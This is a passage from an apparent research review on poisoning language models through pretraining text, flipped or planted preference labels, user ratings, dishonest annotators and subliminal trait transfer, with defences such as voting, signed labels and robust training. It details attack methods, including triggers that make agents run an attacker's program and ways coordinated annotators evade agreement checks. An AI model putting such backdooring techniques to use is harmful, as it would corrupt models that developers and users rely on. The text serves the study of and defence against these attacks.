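L(θ) = (1 − ε) L_clean(θ) + ε L_poison(θ)

If the clean model is at a smooth minimum of the clean loss, the poison moves the best weights by a distance proportional to ε. The loss is nearly flat around the minimum, so moving a small distance d raises it by an amount proportional to d². The increase in clean loss is therefore proportional to ε², and halving the poison cuts it to a quarter.

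Their trained models did not follow this rule. The harm was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a was usually not a whole number and changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues prove that the smooth-valley argument cannot produce such exponents, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in real training.

They suggest that rare examples are responsible. In language, unusual examples carry a lot of information. Suppose a learner limits the influence of any extreme example with a cutoff τ. A higher cutoff lets the learner use more of the information in rare examples, but it also gives poison more influence. If the error from ignoring rare examples falls as τ^(−β) and the error from poison grows as ετ^γ, the two are equal when:

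τ = ε^(−1/(β+γ))

Each error is then ε^(β/(β+γ)). As in the valley argument, the harm is proportional to the square of the error, which is ε^(2β/(β+γ)). This exponent is always below 2, so small amounts of poison do more harm than the simple argument predicts.

In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, the exponent also depends on the amount of clean data per parameter. A number q describes how rare the extreme examples are. The exponent is 2 − 2/q with plenty of clean data per parameter, and q/(q + 2) with only a few clean examples per parameter. When q = 2, these come to 1 and 0.5, so cutting the poison's share to a hundredth would reduce the harm a hundredfold in the data-rich case but only tenfold in the data-poor case. Under the smooth-valley argument, the reduction would be 10,000-fold.

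The difference comes from how many clean examples affect the same parameter as the poisoned ones. Many clean examples outweigh an occasional poisoned one, but when there are only a few, a single poisoned example can determine what the model learns. Reducing the amount of poison only makes this happen less often.

The theory does not model backdoors, but the same reasoning may help explain them. An invented trigger string does not appear in clean text, so adding clean text provides no competing examples. Clean text does compare Boeing with Airbus, so one would expect a larger corpus to dilute a preference for one of them more easily than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues' results show little sign of this before fine-tuning, perhaps because detailed comparisons of two brands are rare even in a large corpus.

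Halder and colleagues measured damage to general performance rather than whether a backdoor works, so their results are consistent with a backdoor needing a near-constant number of poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 250 documents in a larger corpus, they make up a smaller share of it and do less damage to general performance, but the backdoor works just as well. A developer who looks for poisoning by checking overall quality would therefore be less likely to find it in a larger model trained on more data.

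The researchers tested higher poison rates than most studies of attacks do, and they caution that their law may not hold at very low rates. Applying the theory to real language models also depends on assumptions about training that they have only partly checked.

### Backdoors in agents

Many models now work as agents that run commands on a user's computer. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether text planted in pretraining could make such an agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then put each model through clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, the realistic post-training that Souly and colleagues left out.

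One version of the backdoor responded to a rare string of symbols that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other responded to file paths containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a normal request from an Anthropic employee. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the malicious command when planted text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus. A prompt counts as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

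| Model size | File path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7B | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4B | 92.7% | 10.5% |

In a single attempt, the largest agent produced the command 50.9 per cent of the time for file paths and 1.8 per cent of the time for the rare string. The results also varied greatly between training runs. Three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds ranged from 24 to 84 per cent for file paths.

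Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned agents almost never produced the command without a trigger, and their base models scored within one point of clean ones on standard benchmarks. Testing the base model could also have been misleading. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the success rate for file paths averaged 3 per cent after pretraining and rose to 56 per cent after clean fine-tuning, which taught the model the format for responding to requests. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the success rate little.

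The attack's success depended heavily on the style of the planted text. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the attack. Others stated in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that the trigger called for the command. For file paths in the largest agent, the prose version succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts and the imitation conversations on 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than something the model has learned as a fact. The prose version is also harder to filter out, because a filter can look for chat transcripts much more easily than for a false statement in a technical note.

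These results do not fit well with the idea that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned documents. The 0.1 per cent share was 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 documents. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, and on none without the trigger.

Document length explains part of the gap. The reported rates imply that these documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues planted. But 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues planted, and still produced only a very weak backdoor. The behaviour was harder to learn than producing gibberish, because the model had to reproduce an exact command in a setting that the planted documents never showed.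 The backdoor also had to survive three stages of post-training.

The same number of poisoned documents also had different effects in different models. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on 20.8 per cent of prompts in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8 per cent in the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion. Dilution by clean text could explain this, but each figure comes from a single training run. At the 0.1 per cent poisoning rate, success ranged from 3.8 to 20 per cent across the three 4-billion-parameter runs, so chance could account for much of the difference.

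### Why post-training removed one effect and not the other

Larger models were more likely to keep the agent backdoor, but they lost more of the preference for one brand. One possible reason is that post-training rarely includes the trigger, so it does little to change how the model responds to it. A preference with no trigger affects ordinary answers, which post-training changes constantly.

The planted text was also very different. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 questions and answers for each pair of companies, while Hu and colleagues spread their documents over 10,000 technical topics and dozens of styles. If variety and plain statements made the agent backdoor last, Graf and colleagues may have underestimated how durable a value tilt could be. A propaganda campaign that publishes thousands of different articles is closer to Hu and colleagues' method.

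There is also some evidence against this. Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs were also varied and made up a larger share of the corpus, but their harmful effect did not last through further training. Hu and colleagues leave open whether a behaviour that is more than a fixed string would last as well as the one they tested. A direct test would be to train models on varied articles that favour one side of a political dispute, then put them through full post-training.

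An attacker who can write or label post-training data has a much easier task, because the planted material does not have to survive all of post-training.

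## Experiments with poisoned preference data and dishonest annotators

An annotator can bias an assistant by marking the worse of two answers as better. The size of the effect depends on how the developer trains on the comparisons and on how many honest annotators judge similar ones.

### From one false label to the assistant

Developers usually train a reward model to minimise this loss on each comparison:

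loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Each label pushes the chosen answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength proportional to the probability the model currently gives to the other answer being better. Suppose the model is 95 per cent sure that answer A is better than answer B. An honest label for A then pushes with a strength of 0.05 and a false label for B pushes the other way with a strength of 0.95, so at that point one false label cancels 19 honest ones.

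If 5 per cent of the labels on such a comparison are false, the model still ranks the answers correctly, with 95 per cent confidence. A secret trigger helps the attacker here as it does in pretraining, because honest annotators never label prompts that contain it.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then scores answers that the assistant writes itself. A false label changes the assistant only if the reward model generalises from it to new answers and the assistant sometimes writes the kind of answer the label favours. DPO skips this step and trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs, so a false label can change the assistant even if it never writes such an answer itself during training.

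### Flipped labels with a trigger

Rando and Tramèr simulated dishonest annotators in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They used about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. In some of the comparisons, they added the word "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

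The reward model was easy to corrupt. When trained on clean data, the smaller version ranked the safer answer higher 73 per cent of the time. Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of the total, cut this to 42.5 per cent when the trigger was present, so the model ranked the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

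Corrupting the assistant took ten times as much poisoned data. After training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant had the backdoor only when about 5 per cent of the comparisons were poisoned. Three per cent was enough if the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder, or if the developer ran PPO for twice as long.

Rando and Tramèr think 5 per cent is probably impractical for an attacker. They also made the attack easier by assuming that the developer ran no quality checks and reused the same prompts in both stages. In Anthropic's dataset, a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked the answers, so no other annotator's vote could have corrected a false label.

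### Planted comparisons without a trigger

To save money, developers often train on public preference datasets, which gives outsiders a chance to add comparisons. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with six targets, including Pfizer, refugees and Planned Parenthood. They had a language model rewrite good answers to praise or criticise the target, then labelled the rewritten answers as better. In one example, advice about wrinkles ended with praise for Coca-Cola.

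The researchers added 2,000 poisoned comparisons to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic, and 3,500 to a set of 349,000 based on Reddit votes. They also added planted answers to the fine-tuning data. The resulting reward models ranked planted answers above the original good ones 80 to 95 per cent of the time on average, and were as accurate on clean comparisons as models trained without the poisoned data.

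Reinforcement learning then amplified the bias. In each round, the assistant wrote 32 answers to every prompt, the reward model scored them, and the assistant trained on the highest-scoring one. If 3 per cent of answers praise refugees, the chance that at least one of 32 does so is 1 − 0.97³², or about 62 per cent, and a corrupted reward model will tend to score that one highest. In the experiment on Anthropic's data, praise for refugees rose from 3 per cent of answers to 20 per cent after the first round, 79 per cent after the second and almost 100 per cent after the third.

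The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset. Praise was easier to spread than criticism, and five of the attempts to spread criticism ended at 3 per cent or less. If the attack worked so well that the assistant brought up refugees in every answer, users would notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to relevant prompts, but they did not test this.

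They also found a partial defence. A clean reward model rarely picked the planted answers unless most of the assistant's answers already contained the target. Taking the fine-tuning data and the reward model's data from different sources would therefore force an attacker to corrupt both sources.

### Poisoning DPO

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the trigger attack on Anthropic's comparisons, using DPO instead of PPO. When they picked the comparisons to poison at random, they needed 4 to 5 per cent, about the same as Rando and Tramèr. When they picked the comparisons with the most influence on training, 0.5 per cent had a similar effect.

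Finding those comparisons required first training a model on the clean dataset, which an ordinary annotator could not do. The most influential comparisons also differed between models, and Llama 2 shared almost none with Mistral or Gemma. The 0.5 per cent figure is therefore a better guide to what an employee could do than to the danger from contractors. Rando and Tramèr had tried choosing the most harmful comparisons under PPO and gained little, which suggests that DPO helps a well-informed attacker in particular.

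Without a trigger, Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to flip 25 per cent of the labels when they chose carefully and 50 per cent when they chose at random. Baumgärtner and colleagues also used no trigger but needed at most 5 per cent. This is probably because a label favouring a harmful answer contradicts thousands of honest labels, while few clean comparisons mention Planned Parenthood. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) points out that someone who can only flip labels has to work with a fixed set of comparisons. An annotator who writes answers can choose a subject on which there is little to contradict them.

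Models also differ greatly in how easily they pick up a planted preference. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on data in which 3 per cent of comparisons rewarded mentioning Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration after a trigger sentence. The average increase in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B to 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 54 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

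Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data and found that mentions grew roughly exponentially with it. Exponential growth is slow at first, which weakens their conclusion that even a tiny amount of poison can change a model substantially. Their fitted formula for Llama-3-8B (assuming the logarithm is natural) gives mentions of Tesla in 0.06 per cent of answers with no poison, 0.25 per cent when 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, and 4.5 per cent when 3 per cent is.

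Their other tests are more concerning. A backdoor they planted to respond to the years 2024 and 2025 in the prompt also responded to 2026 and 2027, which had never appeared in training. So a developer who found some triggers could not assume that removing the examples containing them would remove the whole behaviour.

A model can also learn a planted preference without acting on it much. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the pairs used for DPO. Two models then gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative in about 99 per cent of pairs, but the attack succeeded in only 30 per cent of one model's answers and 7 per cent of the other's. DPO raises the planted answer's probability relative to the other answer in the pair, but both may remain unlikely compared with everything else the model could write. An auditor could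 therefore overestimate the harm by checking only which of two answers a model prefers, or miss the preference by reading only its normal answers.

### Votes from ordinary users

Some developers also train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give a chatbot's answers. Users cannot write these answers, but they can ask for particular ones. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) told a model to flip a coin and make a false statement if it landed on one side and a true one if it landed on the other. The attacker then upvotes the false statement whenever it comes up. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43 per cent of trials. The coin flip helps the attacker because a rating changes a model most when the model could easily have given either answer.

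The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them planted. They used KTO, a method that learns from single ratings instead of pairs. One planted claim was that a "wag" is an African animal. On two-option questions, the model chose this claim 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent.

The attack failed when the researchers asked what a wag was without giving options, even with 40 per cent of 5,000 ratings planted. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, the model repeated the claim 16 per cent of the time. Changing a coding habit was easier, as 200 planted ratings led the model to write an insecure version of some code in 60 per cent of its solutions. Tilting a model's values is probably more like changing the coding habit, because a model can already give the arguments on both sides of a political dispute and the attack need only make it favour one.

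The effect was much weaker with DPO, at 11 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent on open-ended ones. Hillel and colleagues describe this as comparable to the results with KTO, but the gap suggests that the effect depends a good deal on the training method.

Nearly all these experiments report false labels as a percentage of a single dataset, so they don't show whether an attacker needs more of them as the dataset grows. Hillel and colleagues tested this and found that, with 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose a false financial headline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without planted ratings. They conclude that the number of planted ratings matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for fine-tuning. However, they tested only multiple-choice questions, and 10,000 ratings is a small dataset for a commercial developer.

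Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion, because running PPO twice on data with 3 per cent poison produced a weaker backdoor than running it once with 5 per cent. But a second run only repeats the same prompts, and they did not vary the amount of clean data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that misleading RLHF by adding comparisons may take many of them. This evidence does not show whether 200 false labels would have the same effect among ten million as among 2,000.

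Voters can also tilt a result without casting false votes. LMArena is a public website where people compare two models' answers, and developers use its rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes how a manipulator could find the language in which a favoured model does best and then submit prompts only in that language. The researchers simulated this by adding up to 10,000 copies of real votes. If a developer reused those prompts to test other models, the test would favour models similar to the favoured one. The benign-content claim would be false because of how the manipulator chose the prompts, even if every vote were sincere and correctly recorded.

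### How developers buy judgements

A developer and the people who label its data may know very little about each other, and the labelers may know less. The Chinese-language article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) follows a writer given the pseudonym Katya. A company called Crossing Hurdles advertised a copywriting job and sent her to Mercor, a training data vendor, where an AI interviewed her. She signed a contract that required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

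On her first project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging answers, and workers at a later stage reviewed the results. Managers never told her whose model she was training and referred only to "the client". For a later project, Mercor offered her an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

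Deliberately biasing the criteria can have a large effect, because one set can decide the scores of many answers. Some training avoids human judgements. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that when fixed rules score the answers, there are no outside preference labels to poison. Fixed rules work for code, which a program can run, but no program can check whether an answer about immigration is fair. Using a model as the judge removes the risk of dishonest contractors, but a single model then produces every label, and those labels may carry traits that nobody can see in them.

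Documented failures in annotation mostly involve poor work and leaks. Futurism reports on internal documents from Scale AI, another vendor, about a project to train Google's models. For 11 months from March 2023, contractors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and GPT-generated reasoning, and many still got paid. They seem to have wanted easy money, but someone trying to influence the model could presumably have passed the same checks with more careful work.

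Time pressure makes checking harder. A worker at Appen, a Google contractor, warned the US Congress that the required speed could make the Bard chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous", according to Fortune (2023). TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes project documents that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. An outsider who changed the instructions in an editable document could have influenced honest annotators without labelling anything.

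In 2026, attackers broke into the AI startup Mercor through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source package. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The reported damage was that data, including training methods, was exposed, not that labels were altered.

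When competing developers use the same vendor, a single intruder or dishonest group could affect several models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor also wants Chinese AI developers as customers. A developer comparing its model with a rival's to look for a planted bias would need to know whether both had bought labels from the same people.

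### Three votes per item

Suppose 5 per cent of annotators are dishonest and always vote for the same side. The developer assigns three annotators at random to each item and uses the majority's choice. At least two of the three are dishonest with a probability of:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7 per cent

If the honest annotators all agree, dishonest annotators win only the items on which they outnumber the honest ones. In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, poisoning 0.7 per cent of the data would have been too little for the backdoor to survive PPO, but enough to corrupt the reward model.

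Suppose three annotators vote on whether an answer about immigration is fair, the majority decides, and honest annotators are evenly divided. If one of the three is dishonest and always votes for the same side, that side loses only when both honest annotators vote against it, which happens a quarter of the time. One dishonest vote therefore raises that side's chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent.

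Most items have no dishonest voter, so the average effect across all evenly divided items is smaller. The table shows how often the dishonest side wins.

| Votes per item | Honest annotators all agree | Honest annotators split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 54.7% |
| 101 | Almost never | 69% |

Repeated labelling defends very well against dishonest annotators when honest people agree, but it makes matters worse when they are divided. With 101 votes, the honest votes roughly cancel out, and about five dishonest votes on one side often decide the result. A developer can avoid this by training on every individual vote instead of the majority's choice. The reward model would then learn that 52.5 per cent of people prefer the dishonest side's answer. This shift of 2.5 points stays the same however many people vote, provided the share of dishonest votes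 doesn't change.

These figures are for dishonest annotators who cannot choose their items. If they can pick their tasks or write their own prompts, they can concentrate on a few subjects and become the majority there. Assigning items at random is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort.

### Test questions and agreement statistics

Vendors can mix in test questions whose answers they already know and dismiss annotators who get too many wrong. This should catch people who submit gibberish. But an annotator who lies only about immigration would answer the test questions correctly, and a vendor cannot write a test question about immigration without deciding which view is correct.

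Agreement statistics measure how often annotators make the same choice. A dishonest annotator is easy to spot when the honest ones all agree. But if the honest annotators are evenly divided, two of them agree half the time. A dishonest annotator also agrees with an honest one half the time, so comparing each annotator with the rest would not reveal who is dishonest.

Members of a coordinated group agree unusually often. On ten questions that split annotators evenly, two honest annotators would agree every time in only one of 1,024 pairs. But 1,000 annotators form about 500,000 pairs, so nearly 500 honest pairs would agree on all ten by chance. With 20 shared questions, the expected number falls below one. To get that much overlap, the developer would have to give many of the same questions to the same people, which few would do if each item needs only three votes. A careful group could also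 disagree now and then to hide the coordination.

### Signed labels and verified people

If every annotator signed their labels with a key tied to a verified identity, one person could not easily pose as fifty, and the developer could remove everything a dishonest annotator had labelled. The same checks would let a developer limit how many ratings it accepts from each chatbot user. With a limit of five, the 100 planted ratings in Hillel and colleagues' test would take 20 people.

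The labels could still be insincere, since a contractor can sign a label that GPT chose and a verified person can take a bribe. Mercor's background checks and monitoring software also collected sensitive information. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the breach exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Katya and most of the other workers in the article asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. People with that fear might not answer political questions honestly under their own names.

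A vendor could reduce this risk by verifying annotators itself and giving the developer only a stable pseudonym for each person. The developer could then limit and trace each person's labels without learning who they are, but it would have to trust the vendor not to invent people.

### Robust and strategy-proof rules

Another approach is to limit the damage from bad labels when combining them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO designed for an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels. Methods designed for random mistakes do not necessarily work against deliberate ones. When Fu and colleagues tested rDPO, a variant built for noisy labels, the attack's average effect fell only from 30.0 to 28.6. Another variant, IPO, reduced it to 22.7. Such methods also need some notion of a correct label, which is missing when opinion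 on a question is evenly divided. Some attacks, such as Baumgärtner and colleagues', do not flip existing labels.

Annotators may also exaggerate to get their way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators who understand how a developer combines their answers can have reasons to misreport them. A rule for combining answers is strategy-proof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting. Suppose three people want a chatbot's bluntness set at 2, 4 and 6, and the developer takes the average, 4. The third person can claim to want 10, which moves the average to 5.3, closer to the 6 they actually want. If the developer takes the median instead, claiming 10 leaves the result at 4.

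*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategy-proof. For one of them, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce the group's benefit from nearly the maximum to almost nothing. This result is theoretical and was not measured on a real model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds, more encouragingly, that RLHF approaches a strategy-proof voting rule if labellers can change only which answer they pick and not how strongly their choices favour it.

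In the example with three votes, annotators only pick a side, so they cannot exaggerate their preferences. A strategy-proof rule removes the advantage of exaggerating, but it still counts a paid annotator's vote the same as a sincere supporter's, so recruiting more people still helps.

### When the minority is sincere

Suppose a government pays 50 of 1,000 annotators to favour answers that support its policy. Another 50 belong to a religious community and favour the same answers because of their beliefs. Within each group, annotators vote alike, disagree with many other annotators and pass every test question. The two groups' labels could be identical, so no analysis of the labels alone could separate them. A developer would need other evidence, such as payments, shared instructions or many accounts created in the same week.

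A developer could instead discard everyone whose votes are unusual. This would remove both groups, and the assistant would learn from a narrower range of people than the developer recruited. Sometimes the people who vote unusually are also the best informed. If most annotators approve directions to a railway station, but the few wheelchair users reject them because the route includes stairs, the developer most needs those few labels. Discarding them would raise the agreement rate, so the dataset would appear to have improved by a common measure of quality.

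## Experiments with training data whose influence cannot be seen in its content

A model that writes or judges training data can pass on its dispositions even through data unrelated to them, so a reviewer could read every line and find nothing wrong.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, a teacher model receives a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) telling it to love owls, then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest, without showing it the prompt. The student then names owls as its favourite animal far more often than a control student trained on numbers the same model wrote without the prompt. Traits also passed to students through code and step-by-step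 reasoning.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to politicians. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers. A student trained on 10,000 number lists from a teacher told to love Trump named him in about 78 per cent. Students trained on politicians' number lists also refused fewer questions about politicians. A simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's number lists from ordinary ones did little better than guessing, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

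The effect varies widely between models and traits. In the same study, Google's Gemma picked up weaker preferences than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral picked up almost none. Qwen students trained on lists from teachers that preferred elephants named elephants less often than the control did. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that news summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time but never passed on one for giraffes. A developer therefore can't test one harmless trait and assume that others would behave the same way.

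### Why a shared base model matters

Subliminal learning works best when teacher and student start from the same model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some prompts change when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by:

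Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

Here η is the learning rate. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds for any prompts, including ones about numbers. If the student starts from a different model, its J differs from the teacher's, the two no longer combine into a square, and the guarantee no longer holds.

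The theorem covers only one small step and does not show how strong the resulting trait will be. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in most of the experiments the teacher has the same weights as the student and gets its trait from a prompt. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt's effect is close to adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait. When adding the teacher's vector directly to the original model did not produce the trait, as with giraffes and frogs, the student did not learn it either. Different models represent the same trait with different vectors, which would explain why number lists rarely pass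 a trait from one model to another.

### How much depends on the training method

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning increases with rank, then decreases, and disappears when training updates all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found it only under low-rank training.

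The effect also depends on context. One Qwen student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, compared with 8.9 per cent for the original model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. This is reassuring for a developer who updates all of a model's weights. However, OpenAI has never disclosed how its fine-tuning service trained the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the most consistent effects.

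There is also evidence that a dataset can carry a trait without passing it on to a particular student. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered teachers' traits from datasets that had not affected the students trained on them. When they changed how the students were trained, for example by updating only the part of the model that converts tokens into vectors, some models that had seemed immune acquired the trait. A dataset that had no effect in one training run could therefore still do harm in another.

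Developers are also unlikely to train on number lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) instead tested faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. Two of five animal preferences passed strongly to the student model despite aggressive filtering, two had weak effects, and one had no significant effect.

All these studies fine-tuned existing models, so they do not show what would happen if the same text were a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. An outside attacker would need the developer to fine-tune on a large amount of model output, and that output would have to come from a closely related model. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples. A data vendor could meet both conditions if its customer builds on an open model, since the vendor can download the same model. Somebody who can only publish web pages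 would struggle to meet either.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that traits can cross between model families, so choosing an unrelated teacher is not a sufficient defence. The researchers instructed a teacher model to be brief and to favour a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while answering everyday requests from Alpaca, the set of task instructions that Bhatia and colleagues also used. They then filtered out answers that referred to the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked like ordinary data for training a model to be concise.

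The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set of answers written by Gemma 3. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 then named the target when asked for its favourite religion, leader or country. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. For the first column, the researchers removed a random tenth of the data as a control. For the second, another model filtered the data after reading a full description of the attack and its target. For the third, a model paraphrased every answer.

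| Target | Random removal | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the examples. The researchers tried 11 defences, including a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for the same four targets. In GPT-4.1 Mini, that classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin, but the other three targets still came up in 34 to 56 per cent of answers. Some of the same defences had caught every example of an older attack that used a conspicuous trigger word.

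Nobody yet knows what in the data carries the preference. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn associations between styles of wording and particular subjects during pretraining. One of the few pro-UK examples the filter caught was a list of party supplies that included "bin liners", which the paraphrasing model changed to "trash bags". A clue like this is easy to spot, but thousands of fainter ones might together carry the preference. Stronger clues do not always work better. When the researchers had a steered teacher praise the target openly and left the praise in, the preference usually transferred less well than it did from the filtered data.

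The attack's effect depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. The main experiments used data that came entirely from the biased teacher. An attacker would therefore have to supply much of a fine-tuning set, as a vendor or a compromised teacher model could, and a developer could weaken the attack by mixing data from independent sources. The study did not cover pretraining or reinforcement learning, or test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the automated filters missed.

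### Indirect poisoning in pretraining

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to test a way for dataset owners to check whether someone had trained on their data. The owner picks a secret prompt and response, both made of random tokens, and adds text that teaches the model to answer the prompt with the response, although neither sequence appears in the dataset. This works because the text changes the model's weights in nearly the same way as training on the secret pair would.

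The models had between 135 million and 1.4 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on 10 billion tokens, the planted text made up less than 0.005 per cent of the corpus, or under 500,000 tokens. Benchmark scores barely changed, but the secret response was easy to detect. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a model that had never seen the data would have a chance of 20 ÷ 49,136, or about 0.04 per cent, of ranking a given secret token among its 20 likeliest. The chance of doing so for all five tokens of a response is:

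(20 ÷ 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷

A data owner could use such a test to challenge a developer's claim that its data inventory is complete. If the model has learned the secret, the developer almost certainly trained on the owner's dataset, even if the inventory doesn't list it.

The method is much less developed as a way to plant values. The secret was a meaningless sequence, and the experiment did not test whether it survives post-training. An attacker would need to know the developer's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and have enough computing power to train a similar model, although poison made with one size of model did work on others. Searching the corpus for the secret would find nothing, but the planted text reads as gibberish and an ordinary quality classifier rejected all of it, so basic filtering would remove it.

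### Narrow data with broad effects

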